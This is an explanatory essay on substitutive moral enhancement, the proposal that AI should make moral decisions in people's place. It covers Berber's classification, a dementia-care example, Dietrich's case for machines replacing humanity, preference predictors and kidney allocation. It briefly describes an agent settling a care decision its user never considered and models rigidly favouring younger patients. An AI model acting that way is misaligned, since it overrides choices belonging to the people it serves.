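# Substitutive moral enhancement: letting an AI make moral decisions in place of the person

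## What it means to let an AI make a moral decision for someone

Substitutive moral enhancement is the proposal that an AI that judges moral questions better than people do should decide those questions, and that people should carry out its decisions. Andrea Berber, a philosopher at the University of Belgrade, introduced the name in the handbook chapter *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (2025), but the idea is older. It belongs to a wider debate about moral enhancement, which means any intervention meant to improve people's moral capacities or conduct, such as a school ethics class or a drug taken to reduce aggression.

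Societies already try to improve people morally through education, upbringing, social norms and the law. Writers on enhancement find these methods slow and think human nature is part of the problem. Berber notes that people overlook information that matters when they are tired, hungry or stressed, and that they favour their own group and fail to act on values they sincerely hold. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu add that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and copes badly with global warming and weapons of mass destruction, so improvement is urgent. Drugs, hormones and genetic engineering might work faster than schooling, but they act directly on the body, and critics object that using chemicals to promote good conduct leaves the person less free. AI does not require intervening in the body, and hospitals, courts and banks already use it to support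 decisions. Using it for moral decisions seemed to some philosophers like the obvious next step.

The proposals are designs for future systems. Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement, although people do put moral questions to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Three types of enhancement and one decision

Berber sorts the proposals into three types. In substitutive enhancement, the AI makes the moral decision and the person only carries it out. In value-driven enhancement, the AI works out what the user's stated values imply in a given case and recommends that. In value-open enhancement, the AI questions the user's moral reasoning without prescribing an answer. The Socratic assistant is the best-known design of this type.

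This classification rests on a coarser division that Lara and Deckers drew in 2020. They called enhancement "exhaustive" when people leave moral decisions entirely to the machine, and "auxiliary" when the AI informs, questions or advises and the person still decides. Substitutive enhancement is the same as exhaustive enhancement, and Berber's other two types are both auxiliary. The older terms remain in use. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, describe them as supplanting human moral judgement and augmenting it, while *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a paper on language models as moral assistants, treats them as the two ends of a spectrum.

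Suppose Anna's father has dementia. Before he fell ill, he told her that he never wanted to live in a care home. Now he leaves the house at night and forgets to turn off the stove, and Anna, who looks after him, is worn out. She has to decide whether to move him into a home anyway.

Suppose first that Anna uses a substitutive system. It takes in the medical records, what her father said and when he said it, Anna's own health and the places available nearby. It weighs his old wish against his present safety and the effect of caring for him on her, and concludes that she should move him this month. Anna signs the contract, packs his things, drives him there and works out what to say to him in the car. The system might give its reasons for deciding against his wish, but she doesn't need to understand them to carry out the decision.

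With a value-driven advisor, Anna begins by stating what matters to her. Suppose she ranks respect for her father's wishes above his safety. The AI gathers the facts and looks for a course of action that fits this ranking. It might find that a night carer and a door alarm would let him stay at home for another year, at a price she can just about afford. If she had put safety first, it might have recommended a care home. Anna still has to choose the ranking and make the final decision. Choosing the ranking was most of her problem, because she already knew that his wishes and his safety conflicted and wanted to know which should take priority.

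A Socratic assistant would not give Anna a verdict. It would ask what her father had in mind when he said "never", and whether he was thinking of the homes he had visited as a young man. It would also ask what evidence she has that he would be safer there, and whether she would blame a friend who did the same. Anna may end up with better reasons or change her mind. She may also remain just as undecided, which Berber counts against designs of this type.

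The three approaches differ partly in what they try to improve. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, distinguish narrow enhancement, which helps a person choose or act more morally than they otherwise would, from broad enhancement, which improves the person's motives or character. Substitution is narrow. If Anna's system broke down the week after the move, she would be no better at such decisions than before. Value-driven advice is also narrow, at least in its aim, while the Socratic assistant aims at broad enhancement. Berber adds the sensible condition that broad enhancement should eventually change what people do, since its purpose is to make the world morally better. But a person can act better on instruction for years without any change of character.

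The border between exhaustive and auxiliary enhancement is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Suppose Anna ranks her values once, never looks at them again, and follows every recommendation without reading past the first line. Her advisor is auxiliary, but she uses it in a nearly exhaustive way. Lara and Deckers similarly worried that value-driven advisors left the user too passive. Liu and colleagues share some of that worry, but they point out that the user can reject the advice, ignore it or get a second opinion.

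They also borrow an argument from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man cannot decide between going to war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he asks a priest, he already knows roughly what the priest will say, so by choosing the advisor he has partly chosen the answer. On this view, nobody can really hand over a moral decision, because choosing to hand it over is itself a moral decision. That seems right, but someone who decides once, at thirty, to follow an AI on every later moral question still gives up most of their moral decision-making.

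### How the decision gets carried out

Lara and Deckers describe two ways in which exhaustive enhancement could put a verdict about Anna's father into effect. In the direct model, the machine controls people's behaviour, for instance through a brain implant, and would make Anna sign the contract whatever she thought of it. In the indirect model, the system tells people what to do, and a machine or a political authority penalises those who deviate. Anna could still keep her father at home, but she might be fined or lose her carer's allowance.

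People who hand decisions to AI today mostly do so in a third way, which is voluntary. They ask a chatbot what to do and then do it, or they give an AI agent a task and the authority to act, and with it the moral choice the task involves.

People often ask AI for personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, people wanted a view on what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of the study's nine domains, but health, career, relationships and money accounted for three quarters of these conversations. Anna's question would probably have been classified under health or relationships, so a count of "ethics" conversations will miss many moral decisions.

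People also report acting on the answers. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 UK residents for a twenty-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and the rate did not differ reliably between low-stakes and high-stakes advice. The figure is probably too high, because 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, which suggests that people tend to answer yes to the question.

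Only some of those personal problems will have been moral ones. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism. In their experiments, a language model's recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though patently absurd reasons could put people off. Many participants seem to have been ready to accept a moral conclusion without an argument for it, provided that nothing about it looked wrong.

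It is much rarer for people to hand over their moral judgement entirely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand fell into the severe category for value judgements, in which users systematically outsource moral judgement to the AI. The same was true of conversations in which users outsourced value-laden decisions and actions across many areas of life. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential to distort what the user believed, valued or did. In one cluster, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent the AI's wording unchanged.

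People delegate tasks to AI more often than they delegate judgement. Researchers at Stanford University found, in early results published by Anthropic (2026), that over half of the Claude conversations they studied involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But the person set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted what Claude produced. Most of this is auxiliary use. The harder case is an instruction that contains a moral decision nobody has noticed. If Anna tells an agent to "sort out Dad's care", and it applies to three homes and accepts the first place that comes free, the agent has settled what to do about her father's wish without Anna ever considering the question.

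### Berber's three tests

Berber compares the types using three tests from the wider enhancement debate. The first is effectiveness, or how far a method leads to morally better decisions and conduct. The second is how the method affects the user's autonomy. The third is how it affects moral skill. Berber holds that a method need not make anyone a more skilful judge, but it should not cause people to lose the skill or stop them from acquiring it.

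Autonomy has three aspects in this scheme. Freedom from coercion means that nothing, whether a threat or a drug, forces the person to act. Freedom to fall, a phrase from the philosopher John Harris, means that the person can choose to do wrong. Self-directedness means that the person acts on their own beliefs and values instead of being steered by another. Berber treats autonomy as a necessary condition of enhancement, arguing that a person who has stopped being a moral agent can no longer be morally enhanced.

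The table sets out Berber's verdicts.

| Type | Effectiveness | Autonomy | Moral skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutive (exhaustive) | High, if the AI judges better than people | Only freedom from coercion survives | Harmful, for want of practice |
| Value-driven (auxiliary) | Brings conduct into line with the user's values, but fails if those values are bad | All three aspects survive | Uncertain; it could help or harm |
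| Value-open (auxiliary) | Doubtful; slow, and may produce no decision | All three aspects survive | Helpful |

Substitution does well on effectiveness and poorly on the other criteria. If the AI judges better than Anna, her father quickly gets the better outcome. But the system steers her, and she gains no practice at deciding. Berber accepts that the AI could explain its verdicts, but doubts that explanations alone would teach her much if she took no part in reaching those verdicts. The good rating for effectiveness also depends on the assumption, which Berber grants for the sake of argument, that the AI is an all-knowing moral oracle. Berber warns that a real one might contain undetected flaws or serve somebody's hidden agenda. People would be less able to notice these problems the more superior the AI seemed.

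These marks also depend on how people carry out the decision, which Berber mentions only in passing. Berber assumes that people adopt the system voluntarily, so they remain free from coercion. A law requiring its use would remove that freedom too, and the direct model removes it by design. Berber's claim about the freedom to fall seems too strong when use is voluntary. Anna cannot go wrong while she obeys an infallible system, but she can stop obeying it tomorrow, and her father's room at home is still available.

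That same liberty makes the version of substitution that is easiest to accept also the least certain to work, because an AI's good judgement doesn't help people who disregard it. Liu and colleagues expect users to accept the moral advice that suits what they already think and reject the rest. An implant would solve that problem completely, but it would take away everything Berber means by autonomy.

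### A proposal with few defenders

Few people have openly advocated substitutive enhancement. Berber names two who presented it as a proposal: Eric Dietrich, who wanted ethical robots to replace human beings, and James Gips, who discussed robots that could override or correct human decisions. Others use it as a thought experiment. Anthony Beavers imagined a machine that knew the right answer in every contested case and considered what would happen to morality if people had one. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Problem of Evil*, Berber (2023) asked whether humanity should give up exercising its moral agency if that would reduce evil in the world, and deliberately left the question open.

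There are exceptions, some of them recent. Takeshita, in *道徳的AIエンハンスメントの擁護* ("A Defence of Moral AI Enhancement"), defends an AI that simply answers moral questions, and notes that existing research rarely does so. Users can still disregard this AI's answers, so it falls short of full substitution. The pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, provided the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, and their values can change as they reflect on moral arguments.

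## The case for handing moral decisions to a better judge

Substitutive enhancement has few open defenders, but the main argument for it is short, and most people already accept most of it:

1. People make moral mistakes in systematic ways.
2. Those mistakes harm others.
3. A machine could make fewer of them.
4. We ought to prevent serious harm when we can do so at an acceptable cost.
5. So we ought to let the machine decide.

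The important word in the first premise is "systematic". If Anna's mistakes about her father were random, she could ask five friends and go with the majority, and many of the errors would cancel out. Any biases she shared with her friends would remain. *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human flourishing, points out that people respond more strongly to one identifiable victim than to many statistical ones, and that they discount the future. Anna's friends presumably do the same, so the same people keep losing out.

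Lara and Deckers (2019, in print 2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, attribute part of the problem to biology. They cite experiments in which identical twins were very similar in altruism, while fraternal twins were not. This suggests that differences in altruism are partly inherited, which is a weaker claim than that everyone has little capacity for altruism.

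The fourth premise has a version for individuals. The paper *Moral Deference* starts from a duty to minimise the risk of one's own wrongdoing, other things being equal. Following someone who is more likely to be right lowers that risk. Moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion from a trusted source without grasping the reasons for it, is therefore sometimes a duty and can even be admirable. People who think deference falls short of an ideal can still accept much of this argument. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that working out a moral truth for oneself may be better in some way, but that the risk of acting wrongly might still almost always outweigh this benefit.

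The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because the others only give people a reason to improve somehow. *Limitations of Computational Morality* identifies two assumptions in this premise, that moral expertise exists and that someone can build it into a machine. The first is perhaps less demanding than it sounds. Anna judges worse after three nights without sleep than after a holiday, so it makes sense to call one judge better than another even while philosophers disagree about what morality is. The second is an engineering claim, and the word "could" makes it too weak to support the conclusion. If a machine could err less, that is a reason to build it, but people have a reason to obey it only if it does err less. The evidence on how well AI judges is a separate matter.

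The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. If Anna would do just as well by listening to the machine and then deciding for herself, preventing harm is no reason for her to hand over the decision. The argument therefore needs the further premise that leaving people the final word results in significant avoidable harm.

### Dietrich on evolution and better machines

Dietrich makes the boldest case for the third premise in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, an essay first published in 2001. Dietrich first claims that people can become more moral and have a duty to do so. A child who enjoys pulling the wings off flies may grow up to see that this is cruel, and countries that once embraced slavery came to see that it was wrong. Dietrich argues that people have to get better at morality, but not at mathematics or music, because those who fall short morally do horrible things to each other and to animals,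 and they can only stop by improving.

A growing child learns that other people are just as real, with their own fears, hopes and pain. The hard next step is to conclude that since I matter and they are like me, they matter too. Dietrich calls this the Copernican turn, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. The more completely someone makes the turn, the more moral that person is. The turn takes sympathy as well as reasoning, since plenty of intelligent people are evil.

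Dietrich doubts that human beings can complete the turn, because evolution gave them strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating. He reports that having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse, and compares this with langur monkeys, among whom a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered. He argues that competition between groups rewarded cooperation with insiders and hostility to outsiders. In his view, the tendency to hate outsiders is part of human nature, though which outsiders a person hates is a historical accident. He connects rape to the evolution of mating, explaining it as an adaptation or a by-product of adaptations.

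This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Dietrich draws. An evolutionary account can explain why a tendency exists without showing that upbringing and law are powerless against it. His example of slavery also counts against him. He says that whole societies considered slavery decent 150 years ago and that every country now forbids it, yet human genes can hardly have changed much in that time. He can answer that moral progress took far too long and that slavery is still widespread. That answer is enough to support delegation, which only requires that the machine reach better moral decisions sooner than people would, even if people have no fixed limit.

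Dietrich adds that machines would have no such past. If they had intelligence and sympathy, they would complete the Copernican turn at once and know that slavery was wrong as soon as they considered it. Sympathy is a felt emotion, so these machines would have to be conscious. Dietrich thinks any machine with human-level intelligence would be, because human beings are themselves conscious machines. This inference is weak, because the human case shows at most that a conscious machine is possible, and an equally intelligent machine of another kind might feel nothing.

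A World Economic Forum article (2016) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. It argues that machines will probably behave more ethically than most people, because designers will not be inclined to build in the human habit of favouring oneself and one's group.

But a machine that did not evolve can still have the faults of creatures that did. *After The Humans Are Gone*, a popular version of Dietrich's argument from 2007, suggests discovering the algorithms that govern the human mind and then removing at least some of the parts responsible for bad behaviour. A machine built that way would start with human faults, and its goodness would depend on how well its builders removed them. Language models also start from human material, because they learn from human writing. So the lack of an evolutionary past is a reason to hope that someone could leave the faults out, but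 it is not evidence that anyone has.

It is also unclear how many supposed human shortcomings one could safely remove. Volkman and Gabriels object in *AI Moral Enhancement* that some of them, such as emotions, seem to be the mechanism of moral response, and that it is unclear what morality would mean without them. Dietrich can accept part of this objection, since he wants to keep sympathy and lose only partiality. But it may be hard to remove one without the other, because a parent's sympathy for a child is itself highly partial.

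### Why human extinction does not follow

Dietrich concludes that people should build these machines and then bring about their own extinction. Volkman and Gabriels call this perhaps the clearest example of exhaustive enhancement, but it is an odd example because it leaves nobody to enhance. Under delegation, Anna is still there to pack her father's things and drive him to the home.

Handing moral decisions to machines is a separate proposal from human extinction. If machines judge better than people and people carry out the machines' decisions, human bias does far less damage, which removes much of the reason for getting rid of human beings. Machines that had made the Copernican turn would also believe that human hopes and fears matter, and Dietrich himself infers that they wouldn't kill anyone.

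He needs other claims to argue for human extinction. One is that machines could carry on whatever is worth preserving in humanity, such as art and science, so continued human existence would be pointless at best. In the 2007 essay he adds that people are destroying other species, citing the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct in a hundred years if the destruction continues at its current rate. But much of that destruction would presumably stop too if people also left decisions about forests and fisheries to the better judge, and obeyed.

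Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* reaches the same conclusion by arguing from well-being. He argues that human lives are much less good than lives could be, artificial creatures could have much better ones, and the planet's resources are finite, so people should eventually devote those resources to the creatures who would live best. He relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that humanity could dwindle over several generations. His argument would work equally well if the creatures were no better than people at deciding moral questions, provided that they lived much better lives.

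### What Gips proposed

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, is the other early proponent Berber names. He presented *Towards the Ethical Robot* at a workshop in 1991 and published it in 1995. In it, he rejects Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require robots to protect and obey human beings, as "laws for slaves". He wants robots that behave like ethical people, and he reviews the main ethical theories to see which ones a programmer could use.

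A robot that judged actions by their consequences would need a way to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict the result of each and rate how good that result would be. Gips locates the ethics in the rating, which he writes as a sum over everyone affected:

Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is how well person i fares and wᵢ is how much that person counts. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. A utilitarian counts everyone equally, and someone who worries about justice might give more weight to those who are badly off. Anna could use this formula for her father, but she would still have to decide how much his happiness counts against her own.

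Gips also argues that it is hard to predict people's well-being in a form that anyone can add up or even compare. He is more hopeful about explicit rules, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten, which includes not killing, not deceiving and keeping promises. The difficulty with rules is deciding what to do when keeping a promise would cause pain. He thinks Aristotle's idea that people become good through practice fits neural networks, which also develop through training.

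Gips then considers what an ethical robot would be for. Hardly anyone could live by utilitarianism all day, because it would mean skipping every restaurant meal and sending the money to starving children. A robot could live like that, and Gips imagines a government or a wealthy philanthropist building thousands of robot "moral saints" and releasing them into the world to help people. He immediately wonders whether we would like the consequences, and adds that the robot might be most useful as an advisor that tells people which action would be best and why.

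Gips's paper does not propose that machines could override or correct human decisions, though Lara and Deckers cite it for that idea and Berber repeats the attribution. The saints act independently, and the advisor leaves the decision with the person. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* comes closer, describing Gips's system as one that offers suggestions for human action, but it leaves out the saints.

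Some moral failures are failures of will rather than judgement. Gips adds that a robot doesn't have to give up pleasures such as a restaurant meal to do what is right. But this advantage helps only when the machine itself acts. If Anna has to carry out the decision, she can know what the machine decided and still put off the phone call for another month.

### The outside view

Another argument for delegation extends the "outside view" to morality. Taking the outside view means relying on base rates, broad patterns or expert opinion instead of one's own feel for the case. Insurers, for example, price policies on statistical risk rather than hunches about the customer, and forecasters start from how similar cases turned out. According to an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which itself opposes deference to AI, defenders argue that people should follow a procedure with a better record than their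 own judgement, and that it is hard to see why moral questions should be exempt.

Philosophers from Adam Smith to Kant and Rawls have asked people to imagine a standpoint beyond their own. The essay notes that in those theories the person who has to choose does the imagining, whereas with AI the standpoint belongs to a separate system, which gives the person a finished judgement.

The outside view has moral force because mistakes in moral decisions can harm other people. Someone who ignores a weather forecast may only get wet, but if a doctor ignores a more reliable procedure for allocating kidneys and trusts her own sense of who should have one, a patient may die who would otherwise have lived. The doctor may value deciding for herself, but insisting on her own judgement is much harder to defend than it would be if only she stood to lose.

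In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), many participants recognised flaws in how people decide who should receive a kidney and were optimistic that AI could reduce them. Most still wanted a human to make the final decision. Some worried about errors or bias against marginalised groups, and others about losing empathy. These views are consistent if a human expert who consults the AI decides better than the AI alone, or if something besides the outcome for patients matters.

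*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that a person should treat the AI's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for her own reasons. In practice, this may lead to nearly the same decisions as delegation. Suppose there are two options, the AI picks the right one 90% of the time, the person does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases. The AI will be right in 18% of all cases and the person in 8%, so if she always sticks to her own view when they disagree, she will be wrong in those cases more than twice as often as she is right.

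On all the evidence, Anna should usually do what the AI recommends. Her own reasons improve the result only if she can identify disagreements with it in which she is probably right. She might manage this if she knew, and the system didn't, that her father said "never" the day after a friend died in a care home.

The Cosmos Institute's essay lists four arguments that a defender of deference might give. One is that people neglect scale, and another is that they are morally confused because their intuitions evolved for small tribes. Both support the claim that a machine could err less. A different argument, that people can't coordinate on problems such as climate change, would favour any authority that everyone obeyed, even one with ordinary judgement. The last is that people fail to satisfy their own preferences, for instance by eating and drinking too much. That harm falls mainly on themselves,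 so a duty to prevent harm to others doesn't settle whether anyone should step in.

The essay responds to the argument from moral confusion by arguing that if people have almost no idea what the best future looks like, they can't be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give a machine. This is a serious objection to letting AI steer humanity's future, but it is weaker in Anna's case, where much of the likely error comes from exhaustion and missing facts.

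### When delegation lowers expected harm

Fewer errors are not necessarily better, because some errors do more damage than others. Delegation lowers expected harm when:

machine's error rate × harm per machine error < person's error rate × harm per human error

Suppose people get decisions like Anna's wrong 20% of the time and a machine gets them wrong 10% of the time. If every error does one unit of harm, letting the machine decide cuts the expected harm per decision from 0.20 to 0.10. Among a thousand families making one decision each, that means about a hundred fewer wrong decisions. But if the machine's errors are three times as harmful as people's, its expected harm is 0.30, and the families do better deciding for themselves. Since the machine errs half as often, the two break even when its errors are twice as harmful.

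Machine errors could well be worse. Anna knows her father, and if she makes the wrong choice she may notice within days that he is miserable. A system that had misunderstood what matters in such cases might recommend something no daughter would consider. If one system makes the same mistake in a thousand homes, it does more harm than a thousand separate mistakes only if the harms compound, for example because every family in the region tries to get a place in the same month. The Cosmos Institute warns that society becomes fragile when too many people act on a single decision rule. But engineers might be able to correct a shared mistake for everyone at once.

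The formula includes only the harm from wrong decisions. Any other harm from delegation, such as a loss of freedom or skill, should be added to the machine's total. If every error does equal harm, the machine reduces expected harm by 0.10 per decision, so delegation is worthwhile only if these other harms are smaller than that. Lara and Deckers argue that we should not necessarily rely on a machine even if it were better at moral reasoning, because they want better moral agents and not only better conduct. They dispute whether these other harms are acceptable, and could do so even if everyone agreed about the error rates.

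The formula should also use Anna's error rate when she has the machine's advice, since she can consult the machine without having to obey it. If its advice cuts her error rate from 20% to 12%, full delegation saves only another 0.02 per decision, and a fairly small drawback to delegating would cancel that. If she dismisses whatever advice she doesn't like and still errs 19% of the time, delegation saves 0.09. The case for substitution over advice therefore depends a great deal on how badly people use good advice.

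### What the argument does not require

The machine doesn't have to be perfect, as Beavers's all-knowing one would be. A machine that is wrong one time in ten can still be a better judge than people if they are wrong more often. Even Dietrich expected his robots to be "not perfect angels". A machine's moral mistakes are not an objection to using it unless they are compared with the mistakes people make.

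The AI does not have to be conscious either. Dietrich thought a moral machine would have to be, because morality required felt sympathy. But delegation depends on whether the decisions are good, so Gips's question of whether a robot that behaves ethically really is ethical can stay open. Lara and Deckers doubt that computers can make moral judgements at all, because they lack emotional sensitivity. In their example, Geoff is about to boil some unknown animals that look like mussels, and the animals speak to him. He might be so touched that he changes his mind, whereas they expect a computer to go on treating the animals as mussels. If they are right, the computer's mistake is a good reason not to leave the decision to it. A machine that felt nothing but reliably recognised that these were not mussels would avoid that mistake.

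Finally, someone who accepts every premise could still hand over only some decisions to the machine. The break-even condition applies to one kind of decision at a time, whereas Berber's question about reducing evil concerned moral agency as a whole. A machine might meet the condition for ranking patients on a kidney waiting list but not for working out what Anna should say to her father in the car.

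## The case for handing over only certain kinds of decision

Berber suggests deciding area by area, and perhaps application by application, whether to delegate moral decisions to an AI. People might accept automated decisions where these would save hundreds of lives but refuse them where the only gain was financial. Berber similarly argues that no type of enhancement tool passes all three tests, so developers should build a variety of them for the different ways people's moral decisions go wrong.

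The law offers a precedent. When a man's neighbour cheats him, a court decides the punishment instead of the victim, because people are poor judges of disputes in which they have a stake. Berber points out that people have given up some of their moral agency here and regard this as an achievement of civilisation.

The precedent of judges shows that it can be right to hand over a moral decision, but not that a machine is fit to make one. Judges are people, they usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn their decisions. Voters can change the law that judges apply. An AI system might offer none of these safeguards.

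Medicine has a precedent for handing over only certain kinds of decision. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, a surrogate, usually a close relative, lawfully makes medical decisions for him. Because the patient gives up no freedom that he could still use, these decisions are natural ones to consider handing to an AI first.

### Treatment for patients who cannot speak

Ideally, patients would leave instructions. But most people never write an advance directive, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises, so the surrogate has to decide.

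In many countries she has to choose what the patient would have chosen, even if she thinks another option is better. This standard is known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that his answer should settle the matter. An AI that predicts the patient's wishes takes over only the factual question. Anna delegates much more to her substitutive system, which also decides how much her father's wishes count.

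Surrogates often get the factual question of what the patient would want wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with that figure if the question is yes or no. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a surrogate who remembers a conversation perfectly can be wrong.

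The idea of using a statistical model instead goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler worked it out in 2014 (*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). Their patient preference predictor would use large surveys of what treatment people would want in various situations, link the answers to characteristics such as age, religion and education, and estimate what a particular patient would probably want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores his own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with a personalised version, a language model further trained on material such as the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

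Nobody has yet finished and tested that version, but researchers have tested simpler ones. Starke and Jox argued in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that such a model could not respect a patient's autonomy, because it could not understand the personal reasoning behind his preferences, but they later helped to build a simpler predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

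That score is still modest. If 70% of a population wanted resuscitation, always answering yes would do about as well, and it would be wrong about everyone who would have refused. The comparison with the partners is better evidence because it concerns the same people and the same question.

Language models have reached about the same level. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng showed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, some of a patient's choices between treatments and had it predict the rest. It was right 70.5% of the time in the first experiment. In another, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off. The patients were probably synthetic. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to describe an earlier stage of the same work, used 50 artificial patients modelled on real choices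 about cancer care. GPT-4 did best when the options differed clearly, so it was least reliable on close decisions, which are the ones families most need help with.

Newer models with better information may predict more accurately. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a study in which a model supplied with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this model received the whole interview as input, whereas the personalised predictor would have to learn from years of messages through training.

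Marchegiani also has a more basic objection. Suppose a patient once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her family can read the message, see when she wrote it and judge whether she was joking. They can't do this with the output of a model trained on the message. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fall back on what people in general tend to want and express it in her style, and her family may mistake this for her own view. So Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them to the family unaltered.

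This seems right for patients who left a clear statement. But hundreds of passing remarks about independence, each weak evidence on its own, might together reveal a good deal about what someone would accept, and no family could read them all in one night at the hospital. Researchers can test whether a model can make good use of such remarks, at least on people who can still answer for themselves.

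Hardly anyone proposes letting a predictor decide alone. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but they wanted surrogates to determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's wishes. Some surrogates feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minorities. The fear of bias has some basis, since Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that learned from such data could treat that mistrust as a personal preference.

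Delegation looks most attractive when a patient has no relatives or friends to speak for him. Earp and colleagues point out that even a predictor no more accurate than a typical surrogate would then be a major improvement, because nobody can say what he would have wanted.

### Who gets the kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when the friend or relative who wants to donate to them is not a medical match. Working out the best set of swaps is too complex for people, so several countries use algorithms. But people still have to decide what the algorithm should aim for. In most exchanges, a committee gives each possible transplant a weight. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes this process as often opaque and ad hoc, and tries to base the weights on public judgements instead.

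They first asked 100 people which features of a patient ought to count. Age was the most common answer, followed by behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and then general health. Another 289 people chose between fictional patients who were either 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. These features produce eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and each person judged every pair.

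The researchers turned the choices into a score p for each kind of patient, using a standard model in which the probability that someone prefers patient i to patient j is:

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most favoured patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, has a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. That does not make saving the first patient four times as important, so Freedman and colleagues never let a high score outweigh an extra transplant. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose between solutions that achieve it.

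For example, suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B. Two other patients have type B, and their donors have type A. The first patient can swap donors with only one of them, so the other won't get a transplant from this swap. An ordinary algorithm picks between the two arbitrarily, whereas this one picks the patient with the higher score.

In simulations, both algorithms found a match for about 62% of patients overall. The ordinary one treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the new one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Almost all of the difference affected patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results hardly changed. A committee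 would therefore have to agree only on a ranking, which is easier than agreeing on exact scores.

The simulations show that the algorithm follows the ranking, but not that the ranking is fair. The ranking came from paid online participants, and the 70-year-old might reasonably ask why they should decide. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange and would want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights for one.

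The delegation here is limited, because people make the moral judgement in advance and the algorithm applies it. A language model that chooses between two patients must make that judgement itself. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on similar choices. The models agreed with people when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect, but often disagreed when the considerations conflicted. Two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, however ill that patient was or however much they drank, and two other models always chose the lighter drinker. People were more willing to weigh one feature against another.

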